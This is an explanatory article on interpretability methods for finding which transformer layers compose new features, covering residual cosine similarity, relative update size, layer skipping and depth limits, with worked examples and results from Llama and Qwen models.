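# Finding which transformer layers compose new features: residual cosine similarity, layer skipping and residual erasure

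## The residual stream and what it means for a layer to compose features

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most such models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, want to know which layers build new information out of earlier layers' results, and which only adjust a prediction the model has already mostly formed. To find out, they can compare what a layer adds with what was there before, skip the layer, or erase the model's state at one point and see what stops working. All of these methods depend on how a transformer carries information from one layer to the next.

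### From tokens to a prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and from then on keeps one vector per token position. Each vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer adds to this vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

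A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, every attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of the positions it can attend to. The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one and copies over the weighted average of those positions' value vectors. In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector into a wider space (typically four times as wide), applies a simple nonlinear function there and maps the result back.

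In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer l does this to the stream h_l that enters it:

```
a_l     = Attn(Norm(h_l))
ĥ_l     = h_l + a_l
m_l     = MLP(Norm(ĥ_l))
h_{l+1} = ĥ_l + m_l
```

Norm is a normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard size. The equations here describe a pre-normalisation transformer, which applies Norm only to the copy of the stream that goes into the attention or the MLP. The stream itself is therefore a plain sum. The layer update, or contribution, is what layer l adds to the stream, which is exactly a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} − h_l. After the last layer the model normalises the final vector h_L, multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and converts the scores into probabilities.

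Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so layer 40 can use a result from layer 3 without any layer in between having to pass it on. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also subtract one layer's vector and run the rest of the model. But every update after the first depends, through the nonlinear attention and MLP functions, on the sum so far, so removing layer 10's vector may change what every later layer writes.

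### Features, superposition and composition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a sentence being in French or the current word being a surname. Researchers usually work on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Under this assumption, adding more of that direction strengthens the feature, and projecting the stream onto it measures how strongly the feature is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites successful linear probes and steering along single directions as evidence for the assumption, and several known nonlinear representations as evidence against it. It concludes that the assumption is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

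Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores many more features than its stream has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another. They are only nearly at right angles, so each feature overlaps slightly with many others. Barez and colleagues stress that this hypothesis is also unproven for large models.

Composition means computing a new feature from features that earlier layers wrote. The standard small example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Anna Kowalska" appears in a passage, and "Anna" appears again later. A head in an early layer writes a feature at the position of "Kowalska" that means roughly "the token before this one was Anna". At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer uses that feature to find "Kowalska" and copies it forward as the prediction. The later head needs the feature that the earlier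 head wrote, and Elhage and colleagues accordingly found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

If "Kowalska" is already the leading candidate and a layer raises its probability from 60 to 70 per cent, the layer has improved the prediction without composing a new feature.

### Three questions that "contribution" runs together

Both of those layers "contribute", in the sense that both add a vector to the stream. But "contribute" can mean at least three separate things: that the layer writes a direction that was not in the stream before, that what it writes builds on what an earlier layer wrote, or that the model's output depends on what it writes.

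Of the three, the one about building on earlier work is closest to what people mean by composition, and it has a clean formal version. Write g_l(h) for the update that layer l produces when the stream entering it is h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define

```
δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)
```

The effect of layer i on layer j is the update that layer j makes with layer i's result in its input, minus the update it would make without it. If the difference is zero, the two layers compute independently. Kim and Lim extend the idea to larger groups. For three layers, they take the result of running all three, subtract what each pair produces, add back what each single layer produces, because subtracting the pairs removed it twice, and subtract the original input. The remainder is the part of the computation that needs all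 three layers.

A nonzero δ shows that layer j depends on layer i in this formal sense, which is necessary for composition but does not establish it. Suppose layer i writes a vector in directions that layer j's weights map to zero. The write still increases the stream's norm, so normalisation scales everything down a little more, and layer j receives a slightly smaller copy of the features it does use. Its update therefore changes, even though it uses no feature from layer i.

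Most combinations of answers to the three questions are possible. A layer might compute a new feature straight from the token embeddings, and so write a new direction without building on any other layer's output. It might write a new direction that nothing later uses, in which case the output would be the same without it. The layer that moves "Kowalska" from 60 to 70 per cent writes along an existing direction, yet the output depends on it. That layer builds on earlier layers if it is responding to the candidate already in the stream, but not if it computes its small adjustment independently.

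The cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream gives evidence about whether the layer writes something new. Skipping the layer gives evidence about whether later layers build on it, if we measure how their updates change, and about whether the output depends on it, if we measure how the final probabilities change. Residual erasure replaces one token's vector at one depth with an uninformative average. It also measures an effect on the output, but it tests up to what depth the output still depends on that token's state, not what any one layer does. The logit lens applies the output matrix to the stream partway up the model. It shows how early the final prediction can be read from the stream, which doesn't directly answer any of these three questions about a layer. Because the methods measure different things, two of them can identify different layers as important without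 either being wrong.

### Why depth limits the number of dependent steps

Where composition happens matters because a transformer can do only a limited amount of it per forward pass. In a forward pass, which produces the next token, each layer runs once. Layer 12 can use what layer 11 wrote, but not the other way around, even across token positions. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that information travels at most L steps in a pass through L layers. A longer prompt adds positions to the computation but doesn't raise this limit.

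To answer the question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" by composition, a model must first get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. If the weights that link France to Paris are only in layer 15, and the stream does not carry "France" until layer 20, the model cannot use that link to answer the question in a single pass. It can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as a token and reading it back as input, which starts a new pass from the first layer. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, does this many times.

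Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved this intuition for a task in which the prompt gives the model L functions as tables and asks for a chained lookup: i_1 = f_1(w_1), then i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), and so on up to i_L. A decoder-only transformer with L + 1 layers can do this with a size that grows very slowly with the prompt length n, while one with only L layers must grow as a power of n. Unlike the proofs of earlier limits for multi-layer transformers, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

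The theorem can't be applied directly to real models because it requires impractically long prompts. The proof that the L-layer model fails holds only when H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the prompt length in tokens. With 32 heads of size 128 at 16 bits, the left-hand side is 2^16. Even for a two-layer model, the prompt would then need at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also warns that the bound applies only at astronomically large n, and uses it as an account of the mechanism, not as a prediction.

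A step of reasoning also does not always need its own layer. The literature review in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) includes a 2024 proof, conditional on a widely held conjecture, that following a chain of k induction-style hops takes depth proportional to log k. Fewer layers are enough because each layer can combine hops in parallel. Once every position has the result of one hop, the next layer can join pairs of hops, and the layer after that can join pairs of pairs. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the task and on which positions each position can attend to. Chen and colleagues' chained lookup needs only about log L layers in an encoder, where every position can attend to the whole text, but a small decoder cannot use this shortcut. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers with a number of layers proportional to log n can track the state of a system through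 a sequence of changes and decide whether two points in a graph connect, which fixed-depth transformers cannot do under standard conjectures.

The layer is also a rough unit for counting steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation should count as a separate layer, and whether attention is "deeper" than a plain matrix multiplication. They instead count elementary operations that must happen one after another, and get an upper bound of 11,662 for a single pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length. Most of those operations are parts of sums and products, not steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense.

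These results all concern what depth makes possible. A trained model may still leave much of its depth unused, with each layer making a small correction that hardly depends on the other layers. Checking this requires measuring trained models.

### Where the measurements come from

By early 2025, researchers who pruned or skipped layers had found that many could be removed with little loss on most tasks, though mathematics was a regular exception. But researchers who traced circuits, the chains of components that produce a behaviour, kept finding mechanisms that span several layers. Induction heads are one example. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, describes another, in which early layers write features into a small subspace of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

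Csordás, Manning and Potts, at Stanford, examined this tension in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a May 2025 paper that later appeared at the NeurIPS conference. They studied the same models with several methods, some of them old: measuring the size and direction of each layer's update, layer skipping, residual erasure, the logit lens, and linear maps between a shallow model and a deep one. Most of their work is on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3; the conference abstract also lists OLMo 2. They distinguished two kinds of composition, which narrows the conflict somewhat. They observed that known circuits combine low-level operations into one higher-level operation. They knew of no evidence for the second kind, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the answer directly and at other times feeds its result into another high-level mechanism.

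Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this set of methods in December 2025. They applied it to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and to versions trained to write long chains of thought, and proposed ways to reduce some of the curves to a single number. Others have since used parts of the set. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures the size and cosine of layer updates, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) combines probes of layer updates with interventions on them.

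Five test sets recur in this work:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems.
- MATH holds harder mathematics problems, each with a difficulty level.
- MQuAKE asks questions that chain several facts together, with a known number of hops; its makers built it to test methods for editing a model's knowledge.
- HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding by asking for the most plausible continuation of a short description.
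- AIME24 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students.

MQuAKE's hop counts and MATH's difficulty levels are not interchangeable for questions about depth. A hop count is the number of facts a question links. Csordás and colleagues use a problem's MATH level as a proxy for the depth of computation it needs, but the level measures difficulty, and a problem can be hard for other reasons.

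## The size and direction of a layer's update

The simplest way to study a trained model's layers is to run the model on some text, without intervening, and record each layer's update. Csordás and colleagues compared the length and direction of each update with those of the residual stream entering the layer.

### How large the update is

The relative update size of layer l is

```
r_l = ||a_l + m_l|| / ||h_l||
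```

where ||·|| is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0.1 means that the layer added a vector one tenth as long as the one it received. For the two parts of a layer, the comparison is with whatever each part received: ||a_l|| / ||h_l|| for attention and ||m_l|| / ||h_l + a_l|| for the MLP. The two lengths need not add up to the length of the whole update, because attention and the MLP can write partly opposite vectors.

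Csordás and colleagues took these measurements on ten prompts from GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the relative size drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again. The 8B and 405B versions show the same pattern. A plausible reason for the late rise is that only a normalisation and the output matrix come after these layers, so they have to leave the stream in the form that the output matrix needs.

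The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. The relative size of their later layers' updates is steadier than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. The 32B model has no drop, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. Version 3 of the paper adds OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and reports the drop for all three families, although the 32B Qwen model is an exception.

One token can dominate an average over tokens, because some models keep a very long vector at the first position of the text. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report a 310-fold spike in the first position's norm at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and an 11-fold spike at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a vector 310 times as long as each of the others accounts for about three quarters of the average length. Computing the ratio at each token before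 averaging mostly avoids this. But even that average may jump at the layer that creates the spike, since the first token's update there can be hundreds of times as long as the stream it is added to.

### Why the stream outgrows its updates

Some of the decline with depth would happen even if every layer did equally important work. Adding an update u to a stream h gives

```
||h + u||² = ||h||² + 2 h·u + ||u||²
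```

Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length s to the residual stream, at right angles to everything added before, and that the embedding is small enough to ignore. After l layers the stream has length s√l, so the next update has relative size 1/√l. This is 0.5 for the fifth layer, 0.16 for the 41st and 0.11 for the 80th. In this toy model, the relative size of the update falls with depth even though every layer adds something entirely new.

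It falls gradually, though, from 0.19 at the 30th layer to 0.14 at the 50th. A sharp drop in the middle of a real network therefore suggests that the updates themselves change there, in addition to accumulating.

Pre-normalisation makes the accumulation matter more, because the stream's length no longer affects what a layer writes. If we double the stream's length without changing its direction, the layer adds the same vector as before, and a small update turns the stream by only about half the angle. Late layers would have to learn to write longer and longer vectors to turn the stream as far as early layers do.

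This is the core of the "curse of depth" explanation that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) restates it in terms of the stream's variance, which is its squared length divided by the number of entries if the entries average zero. As variance accumulates, the stream becomes much larger than each new update, and the Jacobian of a deep layer approaches the identity matrix. The Jacobian measures how much each entry of a layer's output changes when we slightly change each entry of its input. If it equals the identity, a small change in the input passes straight through to the output, and the layer's own update doesn't respond to it. Taken at face value, this means the layer can't be building on what earlier layers wrote.

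But that result depends partly on the length of the residual stream. A pre-normalisation layer's update doesn't depend on the length of its input, so doubling the stream's length halves the update's response to a change of fixed size, but not to a change of fixed *relative* size. A Jacobian close to the identity can therefore reflect a long stream, even if the layer still uses its input.

Muhtar and colleagues tested the account by training models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, tuning the learning rate for each and keeping all other settings the same. As depth increased, the variance at the last layer rose and the Jacobians moved closer to the identity. They also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10 per cent. Their table lists 12 effective layers out of 12 in the shallowest model and 18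 out of 32 in the deepest, which doesn't match the shares of 0.75 and 0.53 given in their text. The deepest model still predicted text slightly better than the shallowest, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72 (lower is better), but it had about 2.6 times as many parameters.

Extra layers brought diminishing returns in these experiments while variance grew, but that doesn't show how much of the diminishing returns the variance growth explains. The theorem behind this explanation assumes that vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, and that variance grows exponentially. Muhtar and colleagues describe the growth in real models as slower than exponential. Changing the growth directly, as LayerNorm Scaling does by damping deeper layers, could provide stronger evidence.

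### Which way the update points

Residual cosine similarity measures the direction of an update relative to the stream. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths, cos(u, h) = u·h / (||u|| ||h||). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The three versions are

```
whole layer:   cos(a_l + m_l, h_l)
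attention:     cos(a_l, h_l)
MLP:           cos(m_l, h_l + a_l)
```

In the usual interpretation, a cosine similarity near zero means that the layer writes a new feature, a negative value means that it erases a feature, and a positive value means that it strengthens a feature already present. This follows from treating features as orthogonal directions. A new feature is then orthogonal to the whole stream, erasing a feature means adding a vector that points against it, and strengthening a feature means adding a vector that points along it.

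Hu and colleagues use these formulas but describe h_l as the "resulting residual state". In their equations, however, h_l is the state before layer l, and h_{l+1} is the state after it. The mistake probably comes from a difference in numbering. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* measures the same cosine but writes h_l for the state after layer l, so it compares the update with h_{l−1}.

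The cosine depends on whether u is compared with the stream before or after the layer. If u is at right angles to h and half as long, its cosine is 0 with the stream before the layer but 0.45 with the stream after it, because the later stream contains u. Anyone who followed the wording instead of the formula would mistake a wholly new feature for the strengthening of an existing one.

In Llama 3.1 70B, on the same ten prompts, the cosine goes through several phases, and its last change is a sharp one from negative to positive near the middle of the network. After that, layers mostly write along the direction the stream already has. Csordás and colleagues found a consistent pattern in every Llama and Qwen model they tested. That includes Qwen 3 32B, where the relative update size does *not* drop, so the change of sign and the drop in size are separate effects that coincide in Llama.

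Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in the last layers of Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B parameters. The cosine starts near zero in the shallowest layers, becomes positive, then negative, and finally positive again. They interpret these phases as gathering context, refining features, erasing features and strengthening those that remain. They take the point where the cosine last changes sign as the model's "effective depth". In most of their models, this point is closer to 60 or 70 per cent of the way through the layers than to halfway.

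The separate curves for attention and the MLP can differ a good deal from the curve for the whole layer. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that attention's cosine is positive throughout Qwen 3 but much closer to zero in Qwen 2.5. The MLP's cosine goes from near zero in the lower layers to negative in the middle and positive at the top. If attention's update points along the residual stream and the MLP's points against it, the whole layer can have a cosine of about zero without having written anything new.

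These profiles come mostly from short, self-contained prompts, many of them arithmetic word problems. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* follows complete runs of AI agents on research, coding and table-processing tasks, and reports that their depth profile differs from the one on static tasks. A profile measured on GSM8K may therefore not hold for everything a model does.

### Why a new feature barely changes the stream

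An older and simpler comparison leaves the update out and takes the cosine between the stream before and after a layer. This is the input–output similarity, and one minus its average is Block Influence, a score that Men and colleagues proposed in 2024 for choosing which layers to prune. A low score marks a layer as a candidate for removal. (Some authors, Gahtan and colleagues among them, use the name for the cosine itself.)

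Input–output similarity depends only on the two quantities defined above. Write r for the relative update size ||u||/||h|| and c for the residual cosine similarity cos(u, h). The dot product of h with h + u is ||h||² + h·u, and h·u equals rc||h||². The squared length of h + u is ||h||²(1 + 2rc + r²). Dividing the dot product by both lengths cancels ||h|| and leaves

```
cos(h, h + u) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)
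```

With r = 0.1 and c = 0, this is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The layer has added a vector entirely at right angles to the stream, which on the usual reading is a wholly new feature, and the score has moved by half a per cent. Other combinations give:

| Relative size r | c = −0.3 | c = 0 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.872 | 0.894 | 0.924 |
| 1.0 | 0.592 | 0.707 | 0.806 |

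The similarities in the first row barely vary. For any r below 1, the similarity can't be lower than √(1 − r²), so an update a tenth as long as the stream gives a similarity of at least 0.995, whatever its direction. For small updates, Block Influence therefore mainly measures size, because direction changes the similarity only from the third decimal place on.

Csordás and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between the residuals of neighbouring layers. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in a narrow range of directions. The formula shows that small updates alone would produce the same result. They consider the cosine between the residual and the layer's update more informative, and I agree when the aim is to find layers that compose new features.

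High similarity across many layers isn't good evidence that the layers are idle either. In the toy model of equal updates at right angles, the cosine between the streams after layers 40 and 41 is 0.99, and even between those after layers 40 and 80 it is 0.71. Gahtan and colleagues prove a more general version, using one number to summarize the similarities between all pairs of layers. The number is 1 if all the states are alike and equals the number of layers, L, if they are unrelated. For a stream built from unrelated updates of equal variance, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2, even for a model with 80 layers that each do something different.

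In 15 of the 16 models measured, the states were more alike than in this idealised stream, and correlations between the updates account for most of the difference. Testing whether such similarities predict the damage from removing a layer requires removing the layer.

### Two updates with misleading cosines

Residual cosine similarity records direction only relative to that of the whole stream. A small example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a stream h = (4, 3, 0) has three dimensions, each holding one feature. The first feature has strength 4, the second has 3, and the third is absent. The length of h is 5.

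Suppose a layer adds (3, −4, 3) to h = (4, 3, 0). It writes a new feature, raising the third entry from 0 to 3, but it also strengthens the first feature from 4 to 7 and erases the second, pushing it past zero to −1. The strengthening and the erasure cancel in the dot product, 12 − 12 + 0 = 0, so the cosine is zero. A zero cosine is usually read as a sign that the layer wrote a new feature, but here the new feature makes up only 9/34 of the update's squared length, about a quarter.

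If the layer instead adds (0, −3, 3), the dot product is −9 and the update has length √18, so the cosine is −9/(5 × 4.24), or about −0.42. This would usually be read as feature erasure. The layer has removed the second feature completely, but half of the update by squared length is a new third feature. A layer that uses the second feature to compute the third and then removes the second could produce the same result, (4, 0, 3), so reading the cosine this way would misclassify composition as erasure.

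Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a layer may write a mixture of new, strengthened and erased features, and that the cosine measures only the net effect. They also list superposition as a limitation. The example gave every feature its own axis, but under superposition a new feature's direction may overlap with directions already in use, giving it a nonzero cosine. If the new feature lies at 80 degrees to the stream, the cosine is 0.17, which looks like weak strengthening.

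The size of the cosine also depends on how many features are active. Suppose a stream holds k features of equal strength at right angles to each other. Removing one of them completely gives a cosine of −1/√k, and doubling one gives +1/√k. With 100 active features, these values are −0.1 and 0.1. So a layer can completely remove a feature, even one that a later layer depends on, and the change will be barely visible on a plot that runs from −1 to 1.

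An update that points exactly along the stream lengthens it without changing the relative strength of its features. For example, the update (0.4, 0.3, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the stream (4, 3, 0) and lengthens it to (4.4, 3.3, 0). A pre-normalisation layer rescales its input, so both streams have the same effect on every later layer and on the output matrix. The only consequence is that later updates turn the longer stream slightly less. To raise one feature relative to the others, as a layer does when it moves "Kowalska" from 60 to 70 per cent, the update needs a component at right angles to the stream.

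### How far from zero is far enough

Two random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The standard deviation is about 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and 0.011 for the 70B model, which has 8,192. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, point out that a cosine below −0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six standard deviations below the mean for random vectors.

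Real model vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, so this standard is too lenient. When Patrawala and colleagues compared the updates of neighbouring layers, they also tried a stricter baseline that paired updates drawn independently from those the two layers actually produce. Against it, a typical opposing pair was only about three standard deviations from chance. The same caution applies to comparing an update with the stream. If both have a large constant component, their cosine will differ from zero on every token, whatever features are present.

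A cosine can also be far from chance and still reveal little about what the layer wrote. The square of the cosine is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the stream. At a cosine of −0.1, this share is 1 per cent, and the other 99 per cent is at right angles to the stream. In the second example above, where the cosine is −0.42, the share is still only 18 per cent. Most of what layers write is therefore in directions that the cosine gives no information about. It could be new features or a reshuffling of old ones, as with (3, −4, 3).

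### Erasing what the previous layer just wrote

A negative cosine also doesn't show how many layers earlier the erased content was written. Patrawala and colleagues compared each layer's update with the updates of other layers, instead of with the whole stream, over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Updates from neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned. They found this pattern in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

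Models learn this opposition during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5 per cent of the way through training, and the first signs of it appeared at 21 per cent.

Opposition between neighbouring layers' updates could explain some of the negative stretch before the middle of the network, because the previous layer's update is part of the stream that the next layer writes to. How much it explains depends on the length of the previous update relative to the stream. If a layer's update has a cosine of −0.2 with the previous update and is at right angles to everything else in the stream, its cosine with the whole stream is −0.1 when the previous update is half as long as the stream, and −0.02 when it is a tenth as long. Opposition between neighbours can produce clearly negative values where updates are large, as in Llama's first half. Elsewhere, a clearly negative value means that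 the layer is also writing against older content.

How often neighbouring layers oppose each other also depends on the kind of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers had opposing updates (a cosine below −0.1) at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. GSM8K problems contain many numbers, so profiles measured on them may show more erasure than profiles measured on ordinary prose.

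Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit. If so, a negative cosine can be a sign that the second layer depends on the first, since it has to respond to what the first one wrote. To check this, they scaled one layer's contribution and reran the rest of the model, and the next layer's correction grew or shrank roughly in proportion.

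## Skipping a layer and measuring what changes later

Layer skipping goes further than Patrawala and colleagues' scaling test. It sets a layer's contribution to zero and measures the effect on all later layers. Because it is an intervention, it can provide evidence that a later layer depends on an earlier one, which cosine similarity can't do.

### Running the model twice

Csordás and colleagues first run a prompt normally and record the residual stream h_l at every depth. They then run the same prompt without layer s, so that the stream passes that layer unchanged: h̄_{s+1} = h̄_s, where the bar marks values from the second run. All the later layers run as usual on whatever stream now reaches them. For each later layer l, the layer effect of s on l compares its updates in the two runs:

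```
E(s, l) = ||(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (h̄_{l+1} − h̄_l)|| / ||h_{l+1} − h_l||
```

The formula compares updates because the streams differ after layer s in any case. If layer l writes the same vector in both runs, the effect is 0. If it writes nothing in the second run, the effect is 1, and if it writes the exact opposite of its normal update, the effect is 2. An effect of 1 doesn't always mean that the update has vanished, because an update that keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees also gives 1.

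Skipping layer s can change a later layer l directly, if l reads what s wrote, or indirectly, if s changes a layer in between that then changes l. The layer effect includes both routes, while Kim and Lim's difference δ covers only the direct one.

The formula gives one number per token. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because a deep computation may only rarely need some of the later layers. They plot the results as a triangular heatmap with one cell for each pair of an earlier and a later layer, which is 3,160 cells for an 80-layer model.

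### Three layers with the same cosine

A small example shows what skipping adds to the cosine. Suppose a stream has four slots, each holding one feature, and starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). Three layers then write to it, without normalisation:

| Layer | What it does | Update | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies slot 1 into slot 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Writes the product of slots 1 and 2 into slot 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
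| 3 | Copies slot 1 into slot 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Each layer's update is at right angles to the residual stream it is added to, so all three layers have a residual cosine similarity of 0. Each layer writes to a previously empty slot, but only layer 2 uses another layer's result.

If we skip layer 1, the stream stays at (1, 0, 0, 0). Layer 2 multiplies 1 by 0 and writes nothing, so E(1, 2) = 1. Layer 3 still copies the 1 in slot 1, so E(1, 3) = 0. If we skip layer 2 instead, layer 3 still copies that 1, so E(2, 3) = 0. Only the effect of layer 1 on layer 2 is nonzero.

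Layer 2 is the only layer here that combines features, but skipping it doesn't change what any later layer computes. Skipping a layer tests whether later layers build on it, so we have to skip earlier layers to find out whether layer 2 builds on them.

### Effects on later tokens and on the output

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues pick a random position t_s in the text, skip layer s only at positions up to and including t_s, and measure the layer effect only at later positions, where it is called the future-token effect. Any such effect must have come through an attention head that read the altered tokens, so the variant tests whether the model reuses what layer s computed when it processes later text.

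Hu and colleagues describe the same procedure but measure at positions t ≥ t_s, which include the last position where they skipped the layer. If they ran it that way, their values include some effects on the current token. Including these effects could only raise the maximum, so it can't explain why they also found weak effects from late layers.

Both groups also measure how much the skip changes the prediction. They use the Euclidean distance ||y − ȳ|| between the two runs' probability vectors, which lies between 0 and about 1.41. If skipping a layer lowers the probability of "Kowalska" from 70 to 60 per cent, the distance is 0.14 when one other token gains all ten points and about 0.10 when thousands of tokens share them. KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, is the more common choice, but Csordás and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance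 gave clearer plots. However, changes among unlikely tokens barely affect the Euclidean distance. If a token falls from 1 per cent to one in a million, the distance changes by little more than 0.01, even though the token has become ten thousand times less likely.

The distance also doesn't show whether the model still answers correctly, so a late layer may matter a lot by one output measure and little by another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that depth use varies so much with context that any account of it has to consider the task, the metric and the model.

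### What happens in Llama 3.1 70B

On ten GSM8K problems, the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B behave very differently:

| What the skip changes | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' updates, all tokens | Strong effect | Weak effect |
| Later layers' updates, future tokens only | Strong effect | Almost none, except for a few layers near the top |
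| Predictions, all tokens | Strong effect | About as strong |
| Predictions, future tokens only | Strong effect | Weak effect |

A layer's depth explains a little of this. The last layer can't have any future-token effect because no attention comes after it to carry its output to another token position. But a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 layers after it that could use its output, so a lack of later layers doesn't explain why the effects shrink there.

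The 8B and 405B versions of Llama show the same contrast in their future-token effects. The instruction-tuned 70B model does too, although all its layers seem to matter somewhat more for future predictions. The contrast is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

Qwen 3 32B's late layers also have little effect on future predictions, but its early layers, unlike those of the other models, seem to work independently of what other early layers computed at previous tokens. They accumulate information in the residual stream, and the model starts to combine it across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. From there on, all of the earlier layers' results seem to matter. Measuring only how the early layers affect one another would therefore suggest that the model makes little use of them.

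A simple explanation for the weak future-token effects is that late layers refine a guess about the next token, which has no further use once the actual token is in the text. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *From Words to Amino Acids* that this isn't the whole explanation. They adapted the method to protein models, several of which fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one. For these, they hid 15 per cent of the tokens, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at hidden tokens where they had not skipped it. The hidden tokens never appear in the input, so a refined guess about one of them could still help with another. Late layers still mostly had weak effects.

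The protein results, from 40 sequences, are also less tidy than Llama's. Siji and colleagues found a second region of weak effects among the early layers in every model that doesn't work from left to right. In one of these models, ESM3, the effects are weaker in the early region than in the other.

### From weak effects to independent refinement

Csordás and colleagues infer from these results that layers in the second half of the network refine the current prediction largely independently, using information already in the residual stream. Late layers change the current prediction but have little effect on each other's updates, so they don't form a chain in which each step needs the one before. They also have little effect on later tokens, so they aren't computing partial results for the model to reuse.

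If this is right, the stream has to hold at the same time everything the late layers need. Csordás and colleagues therefore suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck.

The claim of independence also makes a prediction that doesn't involve removing anything. If two neighbouring layers don't depend on each other, we can run them side by side on the same input and add both updates. In the notation of the first section, the normal order and the parallel one give

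```
in sequence:  h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))
in parallel:  h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)
```

The two lines differ by exactly Kim and Lim's δ_ij(h). *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* tests how much this difference matters in Llama 2 7B by running consecutive pairs of layers in parallel, without retraining. Average benchmark accuracy fell by only 1.5 per cent, and the model processed text 1.19 times as fast. This supports the idea that many neighbouring layers depend on each other only weakly. It is weaker evidence about long chains of layers, because each layer misses at most its partner's output and still receives the output of all earlier pairs.

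Independent layers could be useful because, as with repeated measurements, the sum of several layers that make different errors can be more accurate than any one of them. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out their errors in this way. The paper also considers two alternatives, that layers learn to compose or that they take small steps along a smooth path, in which case each step would depend on where the last one ended.

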